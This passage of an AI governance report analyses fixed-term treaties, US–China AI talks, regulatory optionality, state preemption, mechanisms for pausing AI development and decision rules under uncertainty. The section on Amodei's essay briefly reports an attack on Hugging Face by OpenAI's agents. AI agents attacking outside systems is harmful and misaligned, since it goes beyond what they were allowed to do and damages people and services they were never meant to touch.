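An agreement can instead bind its members firmly for a limited time. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001) modeled this compromise formally in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. In her model, states expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how it will divide the gains. They learn this as the agreement operates, and can renegotiate when the term ends. The more uncertain the division is at the start, the more useful a fixed term is to them. Renegotiation is itself a burden, however. A fixed term is also less useful when outcomes vary for unrelated reasons, because members then learn little about the agreement's own effects.

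An invented example shows how an agreement's length affects the way its members share risk. Two states sign an agreement that produces gains of 100 a year for twenty years. One will receive 80 a year and the other 20, but neither will know which it is for five years. Without an agreement, each would get 30 a year. If they renegotiate after five years, they split the later gains equally, but each loses 40 by renegotiating.

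| Agreement | Total for the unlucky state | Total for the lucky state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Permanent, with no exit | 400 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Permanent, but the unlucky state leaves after five years | 550 | 850 | 700 |
| Five-year term, then renegotiation | 810 | 1,110 | 960 |

The permanent agreement has the highest average, but it leaves the unlucky state worse off than no agreement would. A government that can't tell which state it will be may therefore refuse to sign. With the five-year term, both states do better than they would alone. The lucky state later accepts an equal split, which gives it 50 a year, because its partner would otherwise leave and it would get only 30.

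Koremenos tested her argument against the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but some states without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to commit permanently to an arrangement whose effects they could not foresee. The treaty therefore had a first term of 25 years. In 1995, with that experience behind them, its members extended it indefinitely. This well-documented case fits her model, but a single case can't show how often fixed terms succeed.

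If an AI agreement capped the largest training runs, each country's gains could be uncertain. The cap might set the United States back more, because its companies would have to leave more advanced chips unused. Or it might set China back more, if American companies could get better results from the runs that the cap still allowed. A fixed term would limit how long either country was bound by a bad agreement.

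Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap, so the agreement would have to be short or lower the cap automatically. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, a training run within the cap would, after two years, match one using eight times as much compute today. But two years may be too short to learn whether the cap affects one side more than the other.

An end date also gives both sides a reason to stockpile chips in the last year of the term and plan a large run for the first day after it. Negotiators could reduce this danger by requiring a decision on renewal a year before the cap ends, and by letting inspections continue afterward so that neither side would have to guess what the other was building.

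They would also have to decide whether the cap lapses or continues if the two sides can't agree on renewal. A lapse puts the risk mainly on people who think AI is still dangerous, while a continued cap puts it on those who would benefit from more advanced AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, so the two countries could not simply renew it again when it ended in February 2026, however useful they thought the limits were.

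A fixed term gives the least protection if the early division of gains decides everything that follows. In the example, the unlucky state loses ten a year for five years compared with having no agreement, and then recovers. But if its rival used those five years to gain a decisive lead in AI, the unlucky state would have nothing left to bargain with. A government that fears this will ask for a shorter term, more inspection or no agreement at all.

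### The American–Chinese dialogue

The two leading AI powers took a small step towards cooperation in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round of talks that month, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. UDN reported that the next round would be on 27 November. Neither government seems to have announced a result by 4 December.

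In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). If they do, this could eventually help with a pause or with joint rules, since both need tests that the two governments accept.

The incident channel also needs work before it can do much. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff for this. EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, as of 17 November, public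 statements had not explained who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentioned human control of AI without naming any military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, and Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would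 check compliance.

Meanwhile, the contest over chips sharpened. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries' data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 1 December the commerce ministry also complained about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*. Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

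Besides affecting trust, these restrictions affect how a pause could be enforced. Anews reports that Alibaba is training its next main model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is reportedly using chips from Huawei. If China can supply its own developers, a pause will depend more on inspecting Chinese factories and less on controlling the few foreign companies that now make most advanced chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, the supply of the best chips will stay concentrated for some time, and limiting it will remain practical if both governments want to.

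The dialogue has probably made emergencies a little easier to handle. If one government suspected that an AI system from the other country had attacked a hospital, it could ask before retaliating, provided the channel was working. The same contact might help dispel a false rumour of a secret project during a pause. But neither side can use the dialogue to count the other's chips or see inside its laboratories, so it has done little to help with the hardest part of moving to a pause.

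It is also doubtful that the two countries have begun cooperative development at all. They share no rules for building AI, and the United States openly seeks to stay ahead. Trump has said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If so, the dialogue is a way to manage a race, and the two countries would still be racing when they began any later move to a pause.

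Military contacts between the United States and China give some reason for both hope and doubt about cooperation. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officers from the two countries met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss crises and unsafe encounters. But progress on their memorandum on preventing accidents was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. An agreement to limit AI training would require much more of both governments.

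The AI talks also depend on trade relations, since officials are preparing them within the two countries' trade negotiations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A tariff dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks before the incident channel handles its first case.

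## Which laws and agreements keep options open, and at what cost?

A government can prepare for a pause, a national project or shared rules before its rivals agree to anything. It can pass domestic laws that would make each option easier to carry out, and avoid laws that would rule any of them out. Rinehart argued for waiting on the assumption that regulators can hold their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. But an agency can do very little with that authority if it has no technical staff and no right to see a company's test results.

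### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while quickly building the ability to regulate it well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their proposal depends on four assumptions:

- Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits and limit the risks.
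- A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight eventually.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so it can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock think a government can't hire experts and set up secure testing in a few months. If it could, someone could accept the first three and still wait to act.

Several of Winter and Bullock's measures would give officials information they now lack. Reporting rules require companies to send test results and security details to a government agency, while transparency rules require them to publish less sensitive material. Officials who have read such reports for years should find it easier to tell which results are alarming. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that Winter and Bullock say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government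 dropped the rule after Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

Whistleblower protection helps when a company leaves something out of its reports. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, adds protection only for employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would go further and protect people who warn the government of a specific, substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law.

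Government testing lets officials check what companies tell them. It also trains the people who would have to judge whether a future model was too dangerous to release. Winter and Bullock would start by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing agency, more money and a permanent basis in law. Britain's equivalent gets roughly ten times as much funding.

Better security for model weights keeps open the option of holding a model back. If a company discovers that its new model can hack into power stations, it can delay the release until defences are ready, but the delay achieves much less if a foreign government has already stolen the weights. Hiring matters for all the other measures, but private salaries can be many times government ones, so the proposals include a reserve corps of outside experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

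Finally, Winter and Bullock want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time, and it had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. They argue that the threshold would therefore have been more or less obsolete within months, and changing it would have taken a new bill.

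The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments and the later training that produced R1. But a fixed threshold does become less informative about a model's abilities as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then in about 27 months a developer will be able to match today's 10²⁶-operation model with a tenth of the computing.

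### What flexibility costs

Winter and Bullock say their measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless might improve how the world handles the most important invention in history. But a measure that might help could also do harm. For example, a badly protected government database of test results would give spies a single place to look. Winter and Bullock make a similar point against banning AI over a small chance of extinction, noting that AI might also prevent catastrophes. Most of their proposals are cheap enough to defend without the argument for almost unlimited spending.

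Winter and Bullock also answer several objections, including that officials who acquire new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of the measures only gather information or hire people. This is a good answer for whistleblower protection, which gives officials no power over anyone's product. Reporting rules are easier to abuse, and Winter and Bullock admit that onerous ones could hold back innovation.

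Flexibility can also weaken democratic control. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before adopting it. Skipping that step lets an agency respond faster but removes one of the public's few chances to object. Winter and Bullock would limit how much authority legislatures hand over, and argue that an unprepared government is more likely to improvise something much less democratic, such as a secret national project. SB 1047 shows why legislators may still prefer a rigid rule. Earlier versions had a definition that was easier to update, and the sponsors probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them.

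Emergency powers are the hardest case. A president might need to stop a dangerous model within hours, but could use the same power against a company for political reasons. Winter and Bullock think the US Department of War has already punished Anthropic for positions it took in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, and suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

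Leaving those powers out does not stop a government from finding others. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The US government can evidently stop a release, but it did so under rules written to control what foreigners can buy. A narrower power, with a time limit and a right of appeal, might be less open to abuse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress to create a power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

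*Radical Optionality* deals less fully with the danger that governments will use preparation as a reason never to act. A government could collect reports, test models and hire experts for years, and answer every warning by promising to study it. Winter and Bullock say a government should regulate if the need becomes clear, but they don't say what would make it clear enough.

In the earlier made-up project, better testing is worth more when officials are more likely to act on the bad news they notice. Starting the project now was worth 28 + 32r, where r was the chance of stopping in time if the news was bad. Suppose better testing raises the chance that officials notice bad news in time from 40 to 80 per cent. If they act on a fifth of what they notice, r rises from 0.08 to 0.16 and the testing adds about 2.6 to the project's value. If they act on four-fifths, r rises from 0.32 to 0.64 and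 the testing adds about 10.2.

Winter and Bullock note, while arguing a different point, that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. That is a problem for any plan that needs one law now to build capacity and another later to use it. Companies that oppose the second law can cite the first as proof that Congress has already dealt with the matter. Supporters of stricter rules could reasonably back the measures anyway, as Winter and Bullock advise, but they would do better to get part of the later response into the first law.

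### Rules that depend on an event or a date

An if-then commitment is a rule agreed in advance that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. For example, a law might require that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, its developer must keep the weights under military-grade security and block requests for such help before releasing it. Companies know years ahead what the rule will require, and a developer whose models never reach that level doesn't have to pay for these safeguards.

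Somebody has to decide when the rule's trigger has occurred, and that person may have a reason to delay. A company that runs its own tests can avoid the trigger by testing badly. Even an honest tester may be unsure. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for its stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it couldn't rule that out. A company with more to lose from the safeguards might have decided not to apply them on the same results. A law can reduce this problem by assigning the testing to an outside body and specifying who must prove what when the results are unclear.

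A trigger can also come too late. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, the best score rises by 10 points every two months, and the safeguards take six months to install. The trigger then has to be 50 or lower. Since a single new model can raise the best score by more than 10 points, the legislature would need to set the trigger even lower, at a level where many people will see no danger yet.

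The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a well-designed procedure for restoring sanctions, but countries still disputed its use. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, United Nations sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's allies could not block the sanctions. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after it left the agreement, and most of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, shortly before it expired, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could borrow the voting rule, so that a slowdown would begin unless members voted against it, but members could still disagree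 about whether anyone had validly triggered it.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to make legislators reconsider the rule, but renewal can become routine. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, with sixteen of its surveillance powers set to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It extended the other two several times, and they lasted until 2020.

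A rule with an end date can also expire because its opponents only have to prevent a vote to renew it. The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, expired in 2004 when Congress did not renew it, as gun-rights groups had wanted. If AI companies kept growing, an AI restriction with an end date would face richer opponents when it expired than when it began. A useful law may also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data about cyberattacks, lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 because Congress failed to agree on a spending bill that would have extended it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft AI bill that would extend the act through fiscal 2035.

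A review clause only requires somebody to look at a rule again. This avoids accidental lapses, but the rule stays as it is if nobody acts on the review, which is roughly what happened to the whaling moratorium after its promised review. The EU AI Act contains many such clauses, including a yearly check of its lists of banned and high-risk uses. Winter and Bullock note that some of the Act's basic choices are still fixed. For instance, its rules for general-purpose AI apply to models, and it is often unclear whether changing a model counts as making a new one, which would bring its own duties.

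The choice between these clauses, like the rules for renewing a treaty, determines what happens if politicians do nothing. One compromise is a sunset clause that takes effect only if an independent body confirms that safeguards have improved.

### Changing a law before it applies

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices were to follow a year later. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

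The amending law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

The Commission had proposed an if-then rule, under which the duties would begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than those two dates. Lawmakers kept only the dates. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are late again, there will be pressure to postpone the duties again.

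The EU's 27 countries changed a major AI law in about eight months, which is evidence against the claim that such laws are always hard to change. But the duties they changed had never applied to anyone, and rules may be harder to change once companies and regulators have worked under them for years. Winter and Bullock think regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect.

Similarly, Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, but in May 2026, before it took effect, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. By then xAI and the US Justice Department had filed lawsuits over the original law, and no court had yet ruled on them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends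 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Europe's delay was a useful form of flexibility, because enforcing duties that companies had no agreed method of meeting would have made little sense. It was less useful for learning about AI, because the law changed before anyone had to follow the duties, so nobody could find out whether they prevented harm or were too expensive. The delay also penalised companies that had prepared on time, and others may now prepare more slowly for the new dates.

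The better test of flexibility is whether lawmakers can tighten a rule as quickly as they can loosen one. The new bans show that the EU can add a narrow prohibition when nearly everyone agrees on the harm. A rule requiring the largest developers to slow down would face much stronger opponents, and there is no evidence from Europe or Colorado that a legislature could pass one in eight months.

### Should Congress stop states from regulating AI?

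In 2025, Republicans in the US Congress added a ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. This was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The main version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI, which it defined broadly. A later version would have lasted five years and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

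Winter and Bullock thought the ban on state AI laws would have locked the country in. Congress passes so few laws that it probably would not have repealed the ban early or replaced state laws with federal rules. States would have been unable to act while the federal government chose not to. Without a ban, Congress keeps its options open, because it can override a state law at any time. Winter and Bullock add that earlier Congresses had always decided how to regulate a new technology before overriding the states' rules for it.

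States may also learn things that Congress can use. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a conference in December 2026 that states can test different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If one state requires outside audits and another relies on incident reports, Congress can compare the results before choosing a national rule.

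Supporters of preemption fear a different kind of lock-in, in which companies must build their products around fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same conference that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He thinks small businesses would suffer most and might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

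The trade association CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Its count of state AI bills, with 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, is better evidence of a possible patchwork. But few of them can have concerned the training of the most advanced models. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that such training was still almost entirely unregulated in the United States.

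A shorter ban would have been easier to undo. In June 2026, a draft House bill proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, after which states could act again without a vote in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, signed a letter against it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in December about a similar provision. He is right if transformative AI is less than five years away, because the ban would then cover most of the time in which state laws could matter.

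As of December 2026, states are still free to regulate AI, and no federal statute generally overrides their laws. The Trump administration has tried to discourage them. In a December 2025 executive order, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state rules. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this.

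Political pressure has achieved more. In February, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI safety bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee unanimously but died in the Senate.

The leading bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also set federal rules on the same subjects. In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would override only the weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues say that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go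 ahead without him. The new Congress meets in January.

Trahan's version, called floor preemption, would set a national minimum and let states adopt stricter rules, which preserves the options of people who think federal rules will prove too weak. It does less for a state that wants a different approach, such as making developers fully liable for harm instead of requiring audits. Courts might also spend years deciding whether one law is "more protective" than another. Schruers's complaint about differing rules would remain, although the bill covers only developers of the very largest models, who can best afford to comply with several sets of rules.

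### Building the ability to slow down

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. It reported that its model, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The figure is self-reported, and writing code is only part of research, but it helps explain why the issue suddenly seemed urgent.

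On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,200 people eventually signed. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" for security and oversight, according to the text reprinted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder reported that the signatories disagreed with each other. This may explain the letter's wide support, since people who think a slowdown is necessary now and people who hope it never will be can both want the option to slow down.

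Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

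*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, summarises the three steps he proposed. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, with a waiver from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Democratic countries would then seek agreement with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and going as far as a full pause if necessary.

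The limit on the rate of progress is the hardest part to enforce. Amodei compares it to the arms control agreements of the 1970s, which capped the number of missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but according to The New Indian Express, a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei concedes that companies might get around limits on inputs such as computing power. The adaptive speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend have the same weakness, because a regulator can't enforce them without a way to measure progress.

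Other critics worry more about who would control the brake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would protect established companies from new competitors. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. These are good reasons for a public body to set the limits and to choose and pay the evaluators, but weaker reasons for having no brake, since companies would then set the pace anyway.

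AI companies can't reliably slow or halt development by themselves. Winter and Bullock note that a group of companies may write better safety standards than a government could, but it has no legal power over members that break them or developers that never joined.

The Trump administration has refused to help. Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and he rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. China was hostile too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese officials and state media saw the proposal as an attempt to hold their country back. Their suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants the United States to tighten chip controls and widen its lead while it slows down.

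A working brake needs several technical and legal parts, and only some of them exist:

| Part | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to what companies are doing | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators | A legal duty that also binds companies that refuse |
| A measure of the pace | Figures on computing power, and companies' own reports of how much work AI does | A measure of AI's contribution to AI research that outsiders can check |
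| A count of advanced chips | Nvidia requires some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are | A register that covers most of the world's advanced chips |
| Power to stop a release | The US has used export controls, and the EU AI Act lets the Commission order the withdrawal of a risky general-purpose model | An American law written for the purpose |
| Power to stop or slow training | Companies can pause their own work | Authority for any government to order it, with a test for resuming |
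| Permission for companies to agree on limits | Amodei's proposal for an antitrust waiver | The waiver |
| A counterpart abroad | The American–Chinese AI dialogue | Shared limits, and inspectors to check them |

The parts that exist mostly concern the release of finished models, but Amodei and the signatories worry mainly about what happens inside companies before release. If a model speeds up research while its developer keeps it private, a power to block its sale comes too late. The US government could build several of the missing parts without slowing anyone down, including a register of chips and a law specifying who could order a halt, for how long and on what evidence.

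Preparing to limit AI training may still have side effects, because a developer that expects a limit next year has a reason to start its largest training run now. Legislators could reduce this problem by comparing each company's computing use with its level on a date before they announced the rule.

Governments could also test parts of a pause in advance. They could ask each leading company to stop one large training run for a day while inspectors tried to confirm from chip records and power use that it had stopped. If the inspectors couldn't tell, negotiators would know that they were not yet ready to rely on a pause.

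## How should a decision maker weigh a reversible option against an irreversible one?

A rehearsal like that would give governments a better estimate of the chance that a pause works when they need it, and the whole choice depends on that chance. The example below shows how much it matters, using made-up payoffs on a scale where 100 is about the best result anyone could hope for.

### An example with three paths

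A government has to choose a path without knowing whether alignment is easy or hard. It puts the chance that alignment is easy at 60 per cent.

| Path | Alignment easy (0.6) | Alignment hard (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Enforced pause | 60 | 80 | 68 |
| Centralised lead | 70 | 0 | 42 |

If alignment is easy, cooperation does best. A lead brings somewhat smaller benefits because power is concentrated and rivals are hostile, and a pause gives up many of the benefits. If alignment is hard, a pause avoids most of the harm. Cooperation does badly because development continues, and a lead does worst because a race leaves no time for safety work.

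If the government could never change its mind, cooperation and the pause would tie at 68. The payoffs are chosen this way so that any difference in value between the two options comes only from reversibility.

Now suppose the government finds out later whether alignment is easy or hard, and then tries to change course. Let s be the chance that it can move from cooperation to a pause when alignment proves hard, and r the chance that it can lift a pause when alignment proves easy. (In the earlier one-project example, r was the chance of stopping in time. Here s does that job, and r is close to what 1 − k was.) The averages become

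Cooperation: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (20 + 60s) = 68 + 24s

Pause: 0.6 × (60 + 40r) + 0.4 × 80 = 68 + 24r

Cooperation is therefore the better starting choice if s is larger than r, and the pause is better if r is larger. When s is 0.5 and r is 0.25, cooperation scores 80 and the pause scores 74. Swapping the two probabilities swaps the scores.

If every switch were certain to succeed, all three paths would be worth 92, even the lead, because the government could always move to the best path for the facts it discovered. A government that started with the lead would need about a 52 per cent chance of switching out of it, to cooperation if alignment was easy and to a pause if it was hard, to match the 68 that cooperation and the pause are each worth without switching. The history of the American nuclear monopoly gives little reason to expect odds that good.

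The simple comparison of s with r works only for these particular payoffs. More generally, let p be the chance that alignment is hard, G what the world loses by staying paused when alignment is easy (40 here), and H what it loses by not pausing when alignment is hard (60 here). Cooperation is better when

G(1 − r)(1 − p) > H(1 − s)p

The left side is the expected loss if a pause becomes permanent, and the right side is the expected loss if no pause ever happens. For each value of p, the table gives the smallest s at which cooperation is the better choice.

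| Chance that alignment is hard | s needed if nobody can ever lift the pause (r = 0) | s needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any | Any |
| 40% | Above 0 | Above 0.50 |
| 60% | Above 0.56 | Above 0.78 |
| 80% | Above 0.83 | Above 0.92 |

Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can prefer cooperation without knowing much about reversibility. But if they think there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment is hard, they should prefer cooperation only if a later pause is almost certain to work, even if a pause now would be permanent.

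In practice, s and r may be close, because imposing a pause and lifting one both need the consent of the main AI states. Governments that get on well enough to impose a pause can probably also agree to lift it. If so, differences in reversibility matter less than the argument for cooperation suggests, and the choice depends mostly on the payoffs and p.

### When rivals race whatever anyone does

The lead looks hopeless so far because the example leaves out the situation a lead is meant for, in which rivals race no matter what the government does. In this third state, cooperation is worth 10, a pause 5 and a lead 60. We can call the probability of this state q and keep the ratio between the probabilities of easy and hard alignment the same as before.

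Without switching, cooperation is worth 68(1 − q) + 10q and the lead is worth 42(1 − q) + 60q, so the lead is the best choice once q exceeds about 0.34. If s is 0.5, cooperation is worth more in the other two states, and q has to exceed about 0.43 for the lead to be best. If a cooperating government also had an even chance of getting ahead after a late start, q would have to exceed about 0.60.

So a government can reasonably choose the least reversible of the three paths if it is confident enough that the others will fail. But q depends partly on the government's own choice, since preparing for a race can start one. The example treats q as a fact about the rival, as supporters of a lead tend to, and their critics would say this is a mistake.

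### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Everything above needs numbers for p and q, but under deep uncertainty people cannot agree on these probabilities, or even on what could happen. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) uses the term "incredible certitude" for giving exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. One variety is "dueling certitudes", where experts give contradictory predictions because they started from different assumptions. Two researchers who put the chance that alignment is hard at 5 and 90 per cent could easily be an example.

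Some choices can be made without probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the usual first step, which is to drop any option if another does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. In the two-state table, cooperation beats the lead whether alignment is easy or hard, so nobody should choose the lead, whatever they think of the odds. This argument fails once the third state is added, because the lead is the best option in that state.

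Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no uniquely best way to choose among the remaining options, only reasonable ways. The next table applies three of these to the two-state example, with s at 0.5, so that half of all attempts to pause later succeed, and r at zero, so that a pause that starts now never ends. These values are fairly favourable to cooperation.

| Path | Easy | Hard | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
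|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 100 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Enforced pause | 60 | 80 | 68 | 60 | 40 |
| Centralised lead | 70 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 80 |

**Expected value**, the average used so far, favours cooperation by 80 to 68. It reflects everything the decision maker believes, including weak hunches, and someone who faces many similar gambles will do best in the long run by maximising it. But the arrival of transformative AI can't be repeated, and the hunches may be worthless.

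A common fallback is to treat every possibility as equally likely, which gives 75 for cooperation and 70 for the pause. But if someone splits hard alignment into "hard" and "impossible", with the same payoffs in each, each of the three possibilities gets a probability of one third. Cooperation then falls to 67 and the pause rises to 73, so the ranking reverses even though only the labels have changed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the fallback essentially arbitrary in *‘We simply do not know’*, an article on regulation when probabilities are unknown.

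**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst outcome is 60 for the pause and 50 for cooperation, so maximin favours the pause. The philosopher John Rawls defended the rule for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, which Sunstein repeats, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who knew nothing about the odds would choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

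AI fits the first condition well and, if the danger is extinction, the third. People disagree about whether it fits the second. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases cares a great deal about the gains, and would see the pause as giving up far more than $50. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in the economics of climate change, maximin decisions are often too conservative.

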